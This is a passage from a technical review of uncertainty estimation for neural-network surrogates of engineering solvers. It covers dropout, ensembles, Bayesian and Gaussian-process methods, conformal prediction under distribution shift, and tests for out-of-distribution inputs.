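Only the softmax step is specific to classifiers. A ReLU network that predicts a pressure or force also ends up in one linear region along any ray, so its prediction eventually follows a straight line. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) found that this happens almost as soon as the input leaves the training range. Straight lines fitted to the networks' predictions there had an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. The networks extrapolated well when the true relationship was linear but could not follow most curved ones.

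Suppose a surrogate predicts the drag force on a body, which is v²/2 newtons at a speed of v metres per second, and its training data stop at 40 m/s. If the network continues in a straight line from there, it predicts 2,400 N at 80 m/s, where the true force is 3,200 N, and 5,600 N at 160 m/s, where the true force is 12,800 N. Between these two speeds, the distance from the training range triples, from 40 to 120 m/s. A standard deviation proportional to that distance would also triple, but the error grows ninefold, from 800 to 7,200 N.

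The proofs apply to ReLU, but many current networks use smoother units. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) tested a network built from GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU, and found that it diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit flattens out on one side and grows on the other.

This work shows that a regression network's error can grow without limit far from its training data. It does not show that the network becomes more confident there, because a plain regression network outputs no confidence estimate. Whether an uncertainty estimate grows with the error depends on the method used to produce it.

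### A learned variance output

The way to get a standard deviation for a predicted number with the least computation is to give the network a second output for the variance σ² and train both outputs with the negative log predictive density as the loss. This adds almost no computation. For inputs of a given kind, the average loss is lowest when σ² equals the mean squared error, so with a deterministic solver the second output learns the residual variance.

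The network learns the variance from its training errors, which are often smaller than its errors on new runs. If it reproduces its training runs to within 2 mm but misses new ones by 5 mm, its uncertainty estimate will be about 2 mm. Classifiers have the same problem when training keeps raising their confidence on cases they already get right. Developers can correct the average scale of the estimate with held-out runs, but those runs usually come from the same range of inputs as the training runs.

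Outside the range of the training data, the loss does not directly constrain the variance. In a ReLU network, the raw variance output becomes linear along a ray, so the predicted variance may rise or fall there. Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019), in *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks*, therefore proposed an architecture whose variance extrapolates much as a Gaussian process's does. *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training* (2022) instead used artificial inputs from outside the data. On a one-dimensional test curve, its method predicted more uncertainty outside the data, as intended, while the standard variance output used for comparison did not extrapolate correctly.

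A learned variance can also absorb error that belongs under epistemic uncertainty. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) showed this in *Position* with a curve that is hard to fit but nearly noise-free on the left, and simple but noisy on the right. Their networks smoothed over the left side, making systematic errors there. The variance output rose to cover those errors as if they were noise, while the networks' disagreement stayed low. This may not harm an interval, because the total uncertainty can still be about right. But an engineer who uses the epistemic part to decide where to run more simulations would overlook the region where more simulations would help.

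### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units at each training step so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them. Monte Carlo dropout also does this during prediction. The developer runs the same input through the network S times, with different units off each time, and uses the mean of the outputs as the prediction and their standard deviation as the uncertainty estimate.

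A simple case shows what this spread depends on. If dropout acts only on the inputs h_i to the last layer, whose weights are w_i, and switches each one off with probability p, then:

variance of the prediction = p/(1 − p) × Σ (w_i h_i)²

The formula contains neither the true value nor the training data. With the same weights, raising p from 0.05 to 0.20 multiplies the standard deviation by about 2.2, although the surrogate's fit to the physics is unchanged.

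Tangsali and colleagues used a version of dropout called concrete dropout, which learns a separate rate for each dropout layer during training. Its loss is the squared error of the randomised prediction plus a term that discourages rates near 0 or 1. On average, that squared error equals the squared error of the mean prediction plus the variance of the randomised predictions. Training therefore pushes the variance down on the training cases, but no term in the loss matches it to the size of the remaining errors. On familiar car shapes, the standard deviations had to be multiplied by 3.6 to 5.0 to match the errors.

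Dropout can also make the intervals too wide. Song and colleagues note that in a neural operator, dropout may remove channels that the network needs to carry information, which distorts the mean prediction and increases the spread. They randomise only the first stage, which converts the input field into internal features, and leave the rest of the network fixed.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one training run, so most of its extra computation happens at prediction time. Song and colleagues give a range of 10 to 1,000 evaluations per case. With too few, the estimated standard deviation is noisy. Tangsali and colleagues estimate its relative sampling error at about 1/√(2(S − 1)) for S evaluations under ideal conditions, or 16% for 20 evaluations.

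### Deep ensembles and shared errors

A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same architecture and training data. They differ in their random starting weights and in the order in which they process the data, so they can reach different solutions. The mean of their outputs is the prediction, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty estimate. An ensemble of N networks needs N times as much storage as a single network, and N times as much computation for training and prediction. By the formula above, the sampling error of the standard deviation is about 35% with five networks.

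The spread measures disagreement, and disagreement excludes any error that the members share. Write the prediction of member m as:

prediction_m = true value + b + d_m

Here b is the shared error and d_m is the member's own deviation. Subtracting the ensemble's mean removes b, so the spread depends only on the d_m. Suppose a component's peak temperature is 640 degrees and five surrogates predict 598, 599, 600, 601 and 602. Their standard deviation is 1.6 degrees, but their mean is 40 degrees too low. Adding more members would give a better estimate of the spread but would not change the 40-degree error.

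Ensemble members can share an error because they are trained on the same runs, with the same architecture and the same weight penalties. Dropout also misses shared errors, because every pass uses the same set of trained weights. Rescaling can widen the intervals enough to cover the typical shared error, but it cannot identify the cases where that error is large.

Ensembles also miss some variation that is unrelated to shared bias. All members of a standard ensemble train on the same designs, but simulating a different 150 designs would have produced a different surrogate. To measure this missing variation, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 datasets from a known process and trained 10 networks on each. The variance across all 200 networks was larger than a ten-member ensemble trained on a single dataset indicated. Training each member on a random resample of the data did not fully correct the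 underestimate. The researchers recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and checking for bias separately with held-out data.

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) split the variance into a part due to the sampling of data and a part due to randomness in training. The training part, which an ensemble does capture, appeared to be the larger, and the paper offers this as the reason ensembles work well in practice. This answers the concern about missing variance fairly well, but it does not address bias shared by the ensemble's members, which is not part of the variance.

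Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that an ensemble's disagreement can be almost unrelated to what the data leave unknown. In the central example, a hidden switch is equally likely to be 0 or 1. All the training data come from a place where the switch has no effect, and the query concerns a place where the outcome equals the switch. More data from the first place would never reduce the uncertainty, but one observation from the second would remove it. Similarly, if every crash simulation uses the same impact speed, thousands more at that speed would provide little information about a faster crash. More simulations therefore reduce epistemic uncertainty only if they come from the right conditions.

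Young then analyses two kinds of ensemble. One consists of predictors that train across many datasets and learn to use whatever new data they receive. As their training improves, all members converge on the same answer, so their disagreement goes to zero even though the hidden switch is still unknown. The other is closer to an ordinary deep ensemble, whose members each fit one dataset exactly. For a model that is linear in its weights, the variance between members at a new input x is:

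α² × ‖P x‖²

P x is the part of the input that lies in directions the training data never covered, and α is the scale of the random starting weights, which the developer sets. (This α is unrelated to the one in Hein's theorem.) Doubling α doubles the estimated standard deviation but adds no information about the solver. The formula gives some support for using ensembles to rank inputs by uncertainty, since the spread increases as an input moves further in uncovered directions, but the absolute size of the spread is arbitrary.

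The members of an ensemble may also be too similar to disagree much. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that separately trained graph networks converged to nearly the same function. Even when the inputs shifted and errors grew, the ensemble's log score was less than 3% better than a single network's. The mesh graph networks used for crash simulation belong to the same broad family, so developers have reason to check how much the members of their ensembles differ.

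### Bayesian approximations around one solution

A Bayesian neural network replaces the single set of trained weights with a probability distribution over all the weights that are plausible given the data. The exact distribution is far too complex to compute for a large network, so developers approximate it. The Laplace approximation starts from the trained weights and measures how sharply the loss rises around them. It then fits a normal distribution whose covariance matrix Σ is the inverse of that curvature. If J is the row of derivatives of the prediction with respect to the weights, then:

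variance of the prediction ≈ J Σ Jᵀ

The data leave a weight uncertain if changing it hardly affects the loss, and this uncertainty matters if changing the weight alters the prediction. Variational inference, another common method, adjusts a simple distribution to resemble the exact one.

Jiménez and colleagues note that both methods often capture only one of several good solutions. Suppose two sets of weights fit the training data equally well, but one predicts 10 for a new case and the other predicts 14, each with a local standard deviation of 0.5. A Laplace approximation around one set gives a standard deviation of 0.5, while including both sets at equal weight would give about 2.1.

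Calculating the full curvature usually takes too much compute for a large neural operator, so developers often apply the method only to the last layer, which is also more stable. But according to Song and colleagues, this mainly captures uncertainty about how to combine the network's features and ignores uncertainty about the features themselves. If the network never learned a feature that represents a sharp jump in the solution, recombining the existing features will not reveal the omission. Raising the coverage then tends to require much wider intervals everywhere.

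Bayesian methods do reduce the extreme confidence in Hein's theorem. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) attributes that confidence mainly to ignoring uncertainty in the weights. The repair is only partial, as Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, explain. For a classifier with two categories, let the mean score at αx be m and its variance v. The confidence is then approximately:

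1 / (1 + exp(−m / √(1 + πv/8)))

Far from the data, m grows in proportion to α and v in proportion to α². The numerator and denominator of the fraction then grow at the same rate, so the confidence settles at a constant below 1. This constant can still be high, and is about 96% if m = 2α and v = α². Kristiadi and colleagues add a Gaussian process whose variance grows with α³, which brings the confidence down to an even split between the categories.

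The same growth rates limit a regression surrogate, because its standard deviation grows only in proportion to distance. The error in the drag example grows with the square of the distance, so the standard deviation would eventually be too small. A more exact Bayesian calculation might not solve the problem, because the results of *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) suggest that even the full Bayesian predictive distribution may be poorly calibrated.

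### A Gaussian-process layer and feature collapse

A Gaussian process bases its uncertainty directly on distance from known cases. A function called a kernel states how strongly the values at two inputs should be correlated. Near a training case the correlation is high and the variance is low. Far from all of them, the variance returns to a fixed maximum. With a single noise-free training case, the formula is:

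variance = σ_f² × (1 − r²)

Here σ_f² is the maximum variance and r is the correlation between the new case and the known one. The length scale is a learned parameter that determines how quickly the correlation fades with distance. With the kernel that Tangsali and colleagues used, the variance is zero at the known case, about 73% of its maximum one length scale away, and more than 99.9% three length scales away.

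Distances between raw inputs mean little for a car described by hundreds of thousands of mesh points. Tangsali and colleagues therefore use the network to convert each point into a short list of numbers, its features, and replace the final layer with a Gaussian process that measures distance between features. The Gaussian process compares new features with a limited set of learned reference points instead of the whole training set. The surrogate gives its prediction and variance in one pass, but training is more complicated because the features, reference points and kernel must be learned together. A separate output supplies the residual variance, which made up most of the total variance on familiar cars. The epistemic standard deviation on those cars was only about a tenth of the total standard deviation.

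The variance can rise only if unfamiliar inputs produce unfamiliar features. When they don't, this is called feature collapse. The network learns features that help it predict its training data, so it can discard differences that did not matter there. For instance, a network trained on one style of car body might describe the rear mainly by its height and width. An estate car with the same rear height and width as a familiar fastback would then have nearly the same features, even though the air separates from it differently. Those features would be close to the Gaussian process's reference points, so the variance would be low. A better kernel or more reference points would not help, because the features barely distinguish the two cars.

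*Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves, under technical assumptions, that Gaussian processes on the learned features of a ReLU network return to their maximum uncertainty for inputs extremely far from the training data. Far enough along a ray, the network's features are linear in the input and normally move away from all the training features. The proof does not cover an estate car, because its dimensions can all lie within the range of the training cars.

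Some methods constrain the network so that different inputs keep different features. Tangsali and colleagues point out that these methods depend on preserving the distances that matter for the prediction. Even with ideal features, the epistemic variance of a Gaussian process with this kind of kernel cannot exceed σ_f², so an error that keeps growing outside the training range will eventually be larger than the predicted uncertainty.

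## Conformal prediction and the conditions for its coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction comes with a proof that its intervals are wide enough, unlike the methods in the previous section. It measures a trained surrogate's errors on solver runs held back from training and uses them to set the width of future intervals. The coverage guarantee holds for any network, however poor its fit, provided that the new cases resemble the held-out runs in a precise sense. In engineering use, the guarantee is most likely to fail because new cases do not meet this condition.

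### The procedure

Split conformal prediction is the most common version. For a single quantity such as drag, it has four steps:

1. Set aside n solver runs that play no part in training. These are the calibration runs.
2. Give each one a score, for example the absolute difference between the solver's value and the surrogate's prediction.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and α is the share of misses the engineer will accept. Call this score q.
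4. For a new design, report the prediction plus or minus q.

With 99 calibration runs and a target of 90%, α is 0.1 and k is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest error in the drag coefficient is 0.006 and the surrogate predicts 0.290 for a new car, the interval runs from 0.284 to 0.296.

The new car also has a score, but computing it requires running the solver. If the car comes from the same source as the calibration runs, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The interval contains the solver's value when the score is in one of the first 90 places, which has a probability of 90/100.

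The formula also sets a minimum number of calibration runs. With eight runs and a 90% target, k is 8.1 rounded up to 9. There is no ninth score, so only an infinite interval would have the guarantee. A finite interval needs at least 9 calibration runs for a 90% target, 19 for 95%, and 99 for 99%.

### The guarantee and its premises

For a new case, the guarantee is:

P(solver's value lies in the interval) ≥ 1 − α

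If no two scores are equal, the coverage probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), which limits how conservative the intervals can be. The main assumption is that the calibration runs and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one fixed distribution of designs satisfy this. The developers must also fix the surrogate and the scoring formula before they look at the calibration runs. The proof does not require accurate predictions or normally distributed errors. Because it treats the solver's value as the truth, any bias in the solver carries over to the intervals.

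Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, point out that exchangeability is hard to verify and often fails in practice. An engineer can rarely prove that next year's designs will come from the same distribution as last year's.

The stated probability is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases. An engineer calibrates once and keeps the same q, whose long-run coverage depends on which runs were in the calibration set. Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues (2024) note in *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Models using Conformal Prediction* that this coverage follows a beta distribution. For 99 runs and a 90% target, its standard deviation is about three percentage points, so a long-run coverage of 87% would not be unusual. With 1,000 runs, the standard deviation is just under one point.

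### Choosing the score

The absolute error gives every case an interval of the same width. To vary the width, developers can divide each error by the surrogate's predicted standard deviation σ, which makes the interval the prediction plus or minus qσ. This is the one-factor rescaling described earlier, with the factor chosen by rank instead of z-RMS, so it leaves the order of the cases unchanged. A third option, conformalised quantile regression, starts from a network that predicts a lower and an upper quantile, and uses the calibration runs to adjust both.

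*Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* (Chin, 2026) compared the first two scores with dropout and an ensemble. The surrogate predicted the steady temperature of a chip on a 32-by-32 pixel grid. It had 800 training and 200 calibration cases, and the conformal coverage target was 90%.

| Method | Share of pixels covered | Average interval width |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout, ±2σ | 77.23% | 0.021 |
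| Ensemble of five, ±2σ | 52.44% | 0.013 |
| Conformal, absolute error | 88.88% | 0.019 |
| Conformal, error divided by dropout σ | 89.11% | 0.019 |

The dropout intervals were wider on average than the conformal ones but missed more than twice as many pixels, which means much of their width was at pixels that didn't need it. This may be why dividing by the dropout σ barely improved on a constant width.

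Chin attributes the shortfall from 90% to a deduction of 1/(n + 1) in the guarantee, but the standard guarantee has no such deduction. With a single calibration set and 100 test cases, coverage can easily fall one point below the target by chance. Chin also pooled the errors of all pixels, which gives 204,800 scores but only 200 independent cases, so the exact guarantee does not apply to this version.

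In *Multi-Granularity Conformal Prediction for Reliable Neural-Operator Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates*, Jia, Xia and colleagues (2026) used DrivAerML, a public collection of detailed airflow simulations for variants of one standard car shape. They used 400 cars for training and calibration and another 50 for testing. Their network predicted the 5% and 95% quantiles of drag. They divided the 400 cars into five groups, scored each group with a network trained on the other four, and pooled the scores. They then used the pooled scores to correct the quantiles predicted by a final network trained on all 400 cars.

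Before calibration, the final network's 90% intervals contained the solver's drag coefficient for 42 of the 50 test cars (84%). After calibration, they contained it for 47 (94%), and their average width grew from 0.0181 to 0.0227. With 50 cars, chance alone moves the observed coverage by about four points, so 94% is compatible with a true coverage of 90%.

Pooling allows every run to be used for both training and calibration. It also reduced the scatter in coverage from 10.4 to 3.1 percentage points across 500 random resamplings. But the scores come from networks other than the one in use, so the simple ranking argument does not apply. Jia and colleagues present their procedure as a way to aggregate scores, not as one of the standard cross-validation methods.

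### Coverage for each kind of input

Coverage is guaranteed only on average over all inputs. Suppose 80% of a carmaker's designs are saloons and 20% are pickups, and the surrogate predicts drag less accurately for pickups. If all intervals have the same width, they might contain the solver's drag value for 97% of the saloons and 62% of the pickups. Overall coverage is then 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.62 = 0.90. This meets a 90% target exactly, but the team that designs pickups gets intervals that miss the solver's value 38% of the time.

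Gopakumar and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, no method can guarantee coverage for each individual input. The carmaker could calibrate saloons and pickups separately, which would restore the guarantee within each group. That takes at least nine calibration runs per group for a 90% target, and many more for a stable result.

### Coverage of a whole field

For a field such as surface pressure, "90% coverage" can have several meanings:

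- **Pointwise:** at a given point, the interval contains the solver's value for 90% of designs.
- **Share of the field:** for 90% of designs, the intervals contain the solver's values at 90% or more of the points.
- **Whole field:** for 90% of designs, the intervals contain the solver's values at every point.

The difference matters when a decision depends on an extreme value. Chin gives the example of a battery whose hottest cell must stay below 60 °C. Pointwise coverage does not support Chin's argument that the probability of exceeding this limit is less than 10% if the upper end of the 90% interval is below it. On a grid of 1,024 pixels, the intervals could miss the same 20 pixels around the hot spot in every battery and still cover 98% of all pixels.

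The simplest remedy is to calibrate the maximum temperature itself as a single quantity of interest. Chin also mentions a correction that divides α by the number of pixels. For 1,024 pixels and a 90% target, this would take at least 10,239 calibration runs.

Jia and colleagues measured the gap between pointwise coverage and coverage per car. Their network predicted the surface pressure at each point and the typical size of its own error there, and they calibrated it in three ways with a target coverage of 90%. The table gives the results for pressure on the 50 test cars, again with pooled scores.

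| Calibration | Share of all points covered | Average width, relative to constant width | Cars with under 90% of points covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant width | 92.9% | 100% | 2 of 50 |
| Width scaled by predicted error, one quantile over all points | 90.3% | 77% | 15 of 50 |
| Width scaled by predicted error, one score per car | 92.8% | 87% | 6 of 50 |

The second method's coverage over all points almost exactly matches the target, but coverage is below the target for 15 cars and about 84% or lower for the worst few. The three components of wall shear stress, the friction of the air along the surface, show the same pattern, with 15 to 19 cars below 90%.

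The third method is meant to cover at least 90% of the points on 90% of cars. It scores each car by the multiple of the predicted error needed to cover 90% of that car's points, then takes the conformal quantile over cars instead of points. For pressure, 44 of 50 cars had at least 90% of their points covered, and for each component of shear stress, 46 of 50 did.

Constant width's apparent advantage in the last column is probably an accident of pooling. The pooled scores came from networks trained on 300 cars, while the final network was trained on 400 and made smaller errors. When Jia and colleagues took the scores from the same network that made the predictions, coverage with constant width fell below 90% for 19 cars.

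*Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification for Operator Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2024) combined conformal prediction with neural operators before the 2026 chip study, which Chin presents as the first to do so. In predicting pressure over three-dimensional cars, its method was the only one tested that reached a target of 98%. The paper warns that the bands become very wide if the underlying uncertainty estimate is uninformative.

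To cover a whole field, developers can use its largest normalised error as the score, but one bad point then sets the width for all the others. Gray, Gopakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteed prediction sets for functional surrogate models*, found that this can give quite wide bands, and developed an alternative that uses the correlation between errors at different points. They compress each calibration run's error field into a few numbers and enclose these in a zonotope, a many-sided shape made by applying a linear map to a box. They shrink the zonotope towards a central point, using the ranks of the calibration runs to choose the size that gives the desired coverage. They then add an allowance for the detail lost in compression and convert the result back into a set of possible fields. The guarantee applies to the entire field on the solver's grid, but only on average over inputs.

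### Coverage after distribution shift

Once the new cases come from a different distribution, for instance because an optimiser chose them, the ranking argument no longer works. The coverage is then at least:

1 − α − d

Here d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. A distance of 0.3 would reduce a 90% guarantee to 60%. Engineers rarely know d, and Correia and Louizos consider it impractical to estimate without the probability densities of both distributions.

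Chaining surrogates can shift the input distribution between calibration and operation even when the designs stay the same. Chin (2026), in *Breaking the Translation Equivariance Barrier*, linked three surrogates so that an electromagnetic prediction fed a thermal one, which fed a structural one. Each later surrogate was calibrated with the solver's fields as inputs, but in operation it received the previous surrogate's predictions. This mismatch reduced coverage by 58 percentage points. Artificial disturbances of the same size as the surrogate's errors reduced coverage far less, so the size of the input error was a poor predictor of the drop in coverage.

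An earlier version of that paper bounded the loss of coverage using only the difference between the two input distributions. Chin withdrew the bound after readers supplied counterexamples in which the input distributions were identical but coverage was arbitrarily poor. The pairing of inputs with outputs can change even when the distribution of inputs does not, and a check that compares only the inputs would miss this.

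### The claim of guaranteed coverage outside the training distribution

Gopakumar and colleagues (2024) reported guaranteed error bars "even on out-of-training-distribution scenarios". They trained one surrogate on a fluid with a viscosity of 0.001 and tested it at 0.0001. Dropout intervals covered only 7.5% of the solver's values, and conformal calibration raised this to about 90%. For another surrogate, they halved the speed of the simulated waves, and calibration raised coverage from 33% to the 90% target.

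These results depend on the source of the calibration runs. In both tests, the team calibrated on solver runs from the new regime, at the lower viscosity or wave speed. The calibration runs and test cases were therefore exchangeable, even though neither resembled the training data. The claim is correct because the theorem does not depend on the training distribution, but it does not mean that a surrogate calibrated at one viscosity has valid intervals at another.

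An engineer who wants the same protection must know the new regime in advance and run the solver in it. The intervals may also be too wide to be useful. The team took a large network trained on other kinds of physics and tested it on simulations of plasma, the hot ionised gas in a fusion reactor. With 1,000 calibration runs, its intervals reached 90% coverage but were about four times as wide as those of a smaller version further trained on plasma data.

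For that smaller version, the team reused the training runs for calibration because both came from the regime of interest. This breaks the premise that the surrogate is fixed before it sees the calibration data, and a network's errors on runs it has already fitted tend to be smaller than its errors on new ones. Coverage on separate test runs was still 89.8%, which is encouraging, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

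In the same work, a surrogate predicted camera images of plasma in an experimental fusion device, with intervals calibrated only on earlier footage. Coverage was on target for a similar plasma discharge but fell below it for a dissimilar one.

### Weighted conformal prediction

If the inputs shift but the solver stays the same, weighting the calibration runs can restore the guarantee. Stiller, Schneider and Hüllermeier (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Time-Dependent PDEs*, give the weight of a run with input x as:

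w(x) = density of x in use / density of x in calibration

The engineer sorts the scores as before, but adds up the runs' weights in that order and takes q as the score at which the sum reaches 90% of the total weight, which includes the new case's weight. For example, the calibration distribution might be 80% saloons and 20% pickups, while the surrogate's future cases will be half of each. Each saloon then has a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each pickup 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. If the calibration set has 80 saloons and 19 pickups and the new case is a pickup, the total weight is 50 + 47.5 + 2.5 = 100, so q is the score at which the sum reaches 90.

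The method fails safely when the overlap is small. If pickups made up only 1% of the calibration distribution, each would have a weight of 50. With 98 saloons and one pickup in the calibration set, a new pickup would hold about a third of the total weight. The calibration runs would hold the other two thirds, which is less than the required 90%, so the interval would be infinite. For a type of vehicle that never occurs in the calibration distribution, no finite weight exists.

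Weighting requires both densities and assumes that the same input still leads to the same distribution of outputs. This assumption is reasonable for a deterministic solver with fixed settings, but it can fail in a chain of surrogates. The densities are harder to obtain. Developers usually know how they sampled their designs, but Gopakumar and colleagues note that density estimates scale poorly to inputs with many dimensions, and a car's surface mesh has hundreds of thousands of points.

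Correia and Louizos learn the weights from new inputs without the correct outputs, so their method would save solver runs. But their main construction uses the scores of every possible category, so it suits classifiers better than surrogates. They tested it on two image collections and a toy regression problem.

### The method for time-dependent equations

Stiller and colleagues identified a setting in which developers can calculate the weights exactly. They consider a surrogate that predicts the next state of a system, such as the temperatures along a plate, from the current one. If developers calibrate it on early states and use it on later ones, the distribution of inputs changes. When the governing equation is linear and the initial states follow a normal distribution, the states at every later time are also normally distributed. Developers can calculate their mean and covariance from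 the equation, which gives them the densities of the early and later states and therefore the weights.

The team compared its method with four others on simulated data and on measurements of heated plates, fluorescent dye under a microscope and water temperatures in Lake Maggiore. Only the team's method consistently reached the 90% target. For the real measurements, the team had to estimate the mean and covariance from data, and the exact guarantee does not account for errors in those estimates.

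Fine grids are a serious obstacle. In one example that the team solved exactly, the initial values at p grid points are independent with a standard deviation of 1, and all of them then drift by the same amount δ. The total variation distance that enters the general coverage bound is:

d = 2Φ(δ√(2p)/2) − 1

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For a drift of 0.1, d is 0.18 with 10 points, 0.52 with 100 and 0.97 with 1,000. A shift that is hard to detect at one point becomes easy to detect across many independent points. The weights then become extreme, and the bands become infinite. Correlation between neighbouring points can reduce this effect. Stiller and colleagues recommend predicting on the full grid but calibrating only the region that matters, such as the lake depths where certain fish live.

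They argue that in safety-critical work an infinite band is often more valuable than a narrow one with too little coverage, and that an engineer can treat the infinite band as a reason to run the solver. The method's main restriction is that it loses its guarantee for nonlinear equations, including those for airflow and for a car body folding in a crash.

### Scores built on the equation residual

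Ordinary calibration needs solver runs because the score compares a prediction with the solver's value. Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Physics-Informed Uncertainty Quantification*, avoid them by using the size of the equation residual, the amount by which a prediction fails to satisfy the governing equation. If D(f(x)) is the residual of the prediction for input x, the guarantee becomes:

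P(|D(f(x))| ≤ q for a new input x) ≥ 1 − α

Developers can calibrate this score with thousands of surrogate predictions, which take little compute, and repeat the calibration whenever the range of inputs changes. If they use the largest scaled residual in the field as the score, they can also accept or reject a whole prediction and send rejected inputs to the solver. The team applied residual scores to surrogates for fusion plasma.

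The guarantee covers the residuals of the surrogate's predictions, not how far those predictions are from the solver's solution. The surrogate in the earlier metal-rod example would pass the test despite an error of 40 degrees, because its only mistake was in a boundary condition. The main experiments also left boundary conditions out of the score, although the team describes how to add them. Converting a bound on the residual into a bound on temperature or pressure would require solving the equation for every residual within the bound, which the team lists as an open difficulty.

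Recalibration in a new regime can also hide a general failure. If the surrogate violates the equation badly for every new input, q becomes large, and about 90% of the bad predictions still pass. To detect the failure, someone has to compare q with its value from the familiar regime.

The coverage figures for residual scores need care for the same reason. In a fluid-flow test outside the training range, Gopakumar and colleagues report 31% coverage for an ensemble and 96% for their method, against a target of 95%. However, the ensemble's intervals are for the flow itself, whereas their method bounds the residual. Ordinary conformal prediction is the fairer comparison, and it also reached 96% but needed solver runs.

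In the cascade paper, Chin instead divides the ordinary error by 1 + λ|R|, where R is the residual and λ is a constant. This widens the interval where the prediction violates the equation, and the guarantee again applies to the solver's value. Coverage was 89–91% in six tests with a 90% target. This version needs solver runs for calibration, and varying the width helps only where larger residuals accompany larger errors.

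## What counts as out of distribution for an engineering surrogate

Coverage guarantees and measured accuracy may both fail on inputs unlike the earlier solver runs, but researchers disagree about what "unlike" means. Literally, an out-of-distribution input is one that does not come from the training distribution. But Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, point out that this boundary is fuzzy, because nobody can say for certain which distribution a single input came from. In practice, people use more specific tests. An engineer might call an input OOD if:

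- at least one variable is outside the range sampled for training
- the input is outside the convex hull of the training inputs, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all (in two dimensions, a rubber band stretched round the points)
- there are few training inputs nearby
- the input leads to a physical regime that the training runs did not include, such as stall
- the surrogate's error there exceeds a set margin

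Ranges, hull and density can be checked from the inputs alone. Finding the regime or the error usually takes a solver run.

### Ranges, hull and density

A hypothetical surrogate shows how the three input tests differ. It takes two inputs, altitude and Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound). Half its training runs cover take-off, at Mach 0.2–0.4 and 0–1,000 metres, and the other half cover cruise, at Mach 0.75–0.85 and 10,000–12,000 metres.

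| New input | Outside a range? | Outside the hull? | Few runs nearby? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.85 at sea level | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mach 0.58 at 6,000 m | No | No | Yes |
| Mach 0.86 at 11,000 m | Yes | Yes | No |

The range test accepts Mach 0.85 at sea level because each value occurs somewhere in the training data, although the two never occur together. The hull test rejects this combination but accepts the climb at 6,000 metres, where there are no training runs. Both tests reject Mach 0.86 at 11,000 metres, although the prediction there is probably the safest of the three.

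Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, prefer density for this reason. They place a small hump on every training input, add the humps together to estimate the density, and compute:

dissimilarity = 1 − (density at the new input / highest density at any training input)

The score is 0 where training inputs are densest and 1 where no hump reaches, so an input just beyond the last hump gets the same score as one far away. The score also depends on the width chosen for the humps.

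On materials data, low training-data density around an input generally went with large errors and unreliable uncertainty estimates, but the link varied a lot between individual predictions. Schultz and colleagues counted a prediction as good if it beat guessing the average. For a set of neural networks predicting diffusion, 53% of all predictions were good, compared with 85% of those the density test accepted. For steel strength, the figures were 49% and 64%, so more than a third of the accepted predictions were still bad.

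### Why most new designs fall outside the hull

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, use the standard geometric definitions: interpolation is prediction inside the convex hull of the training data, and extrapolation is prediction outside it. They cite a formula for the probability that, of n random points in a square, none lies inside the hull of the others:

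p = [C(2n − 2, n − 1) / n!]²

Three training runs and one new design, each with two random design variables, make four points. The probability that none of them lies inside the triangle formed by the other three is p = (C(6, 3)/4!)² = (20/24)² = 25/36, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This leaves a probability of 11/36 that one point lies inside. Each of the four is equally likely to be that point, so the new design is inside the triangle of training runs with probability 11/144, or about 8%. It is outside about 92% of the time, even though it comes from the same distribution as the training runs.

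With two variables, a few hundred more runs would fill most of the square, but this stops working with many variables. A point is outside the hull if it lies further out than every training point in at least one direction, and each extra variable adds more directions. One direction to check runs from the centre of the design space through the new point. If there are d independent variables, each spread evenly over its range, a typical new point lies about √d standard deviations from the centre, where the standard deviation is that of the training points' positions along this line.

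For two variables, that is 1.4 standard deviations, and plenty of training points lie further out. Koratikere, Dikshit and Leifsson (2026), in *High-Fidelity Aerostructural Dataset of Transonic Wings in Cruise Conditions*, varied 21 parameters, which gives 4.6 standard deviations. They trained on about 2,000 wings, and the chance that any of them lies further out is around half a percent. So nearly all of their held-out test wings must have been outside the hull. Their networks still predicted the surface pressure on those wings with a normalised error of about 2%.

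Balestriero and colleagues measured the same effect on images. Using features from a trained network, they checked what share of test images lay inside the hull of about a million training images. The share fell from 90% with 10 features to 26% with 20 and 1% with 30.

Whether a point counts as out of distribution also depends on how the input is described. If the training points are spread around a circle, a new point on the circle between two of them is inside their convex hull when the input is the angle, but outside it when the input is a pair of coordinates, because the circle bulges beyond the straight line joining the point's neighbours. With coordinates, the empty centre also counts as inside, as Schultz and colleagues note. The same problem arises for a car body generated from eight design variables but stored as thousands of mesh coordinates.

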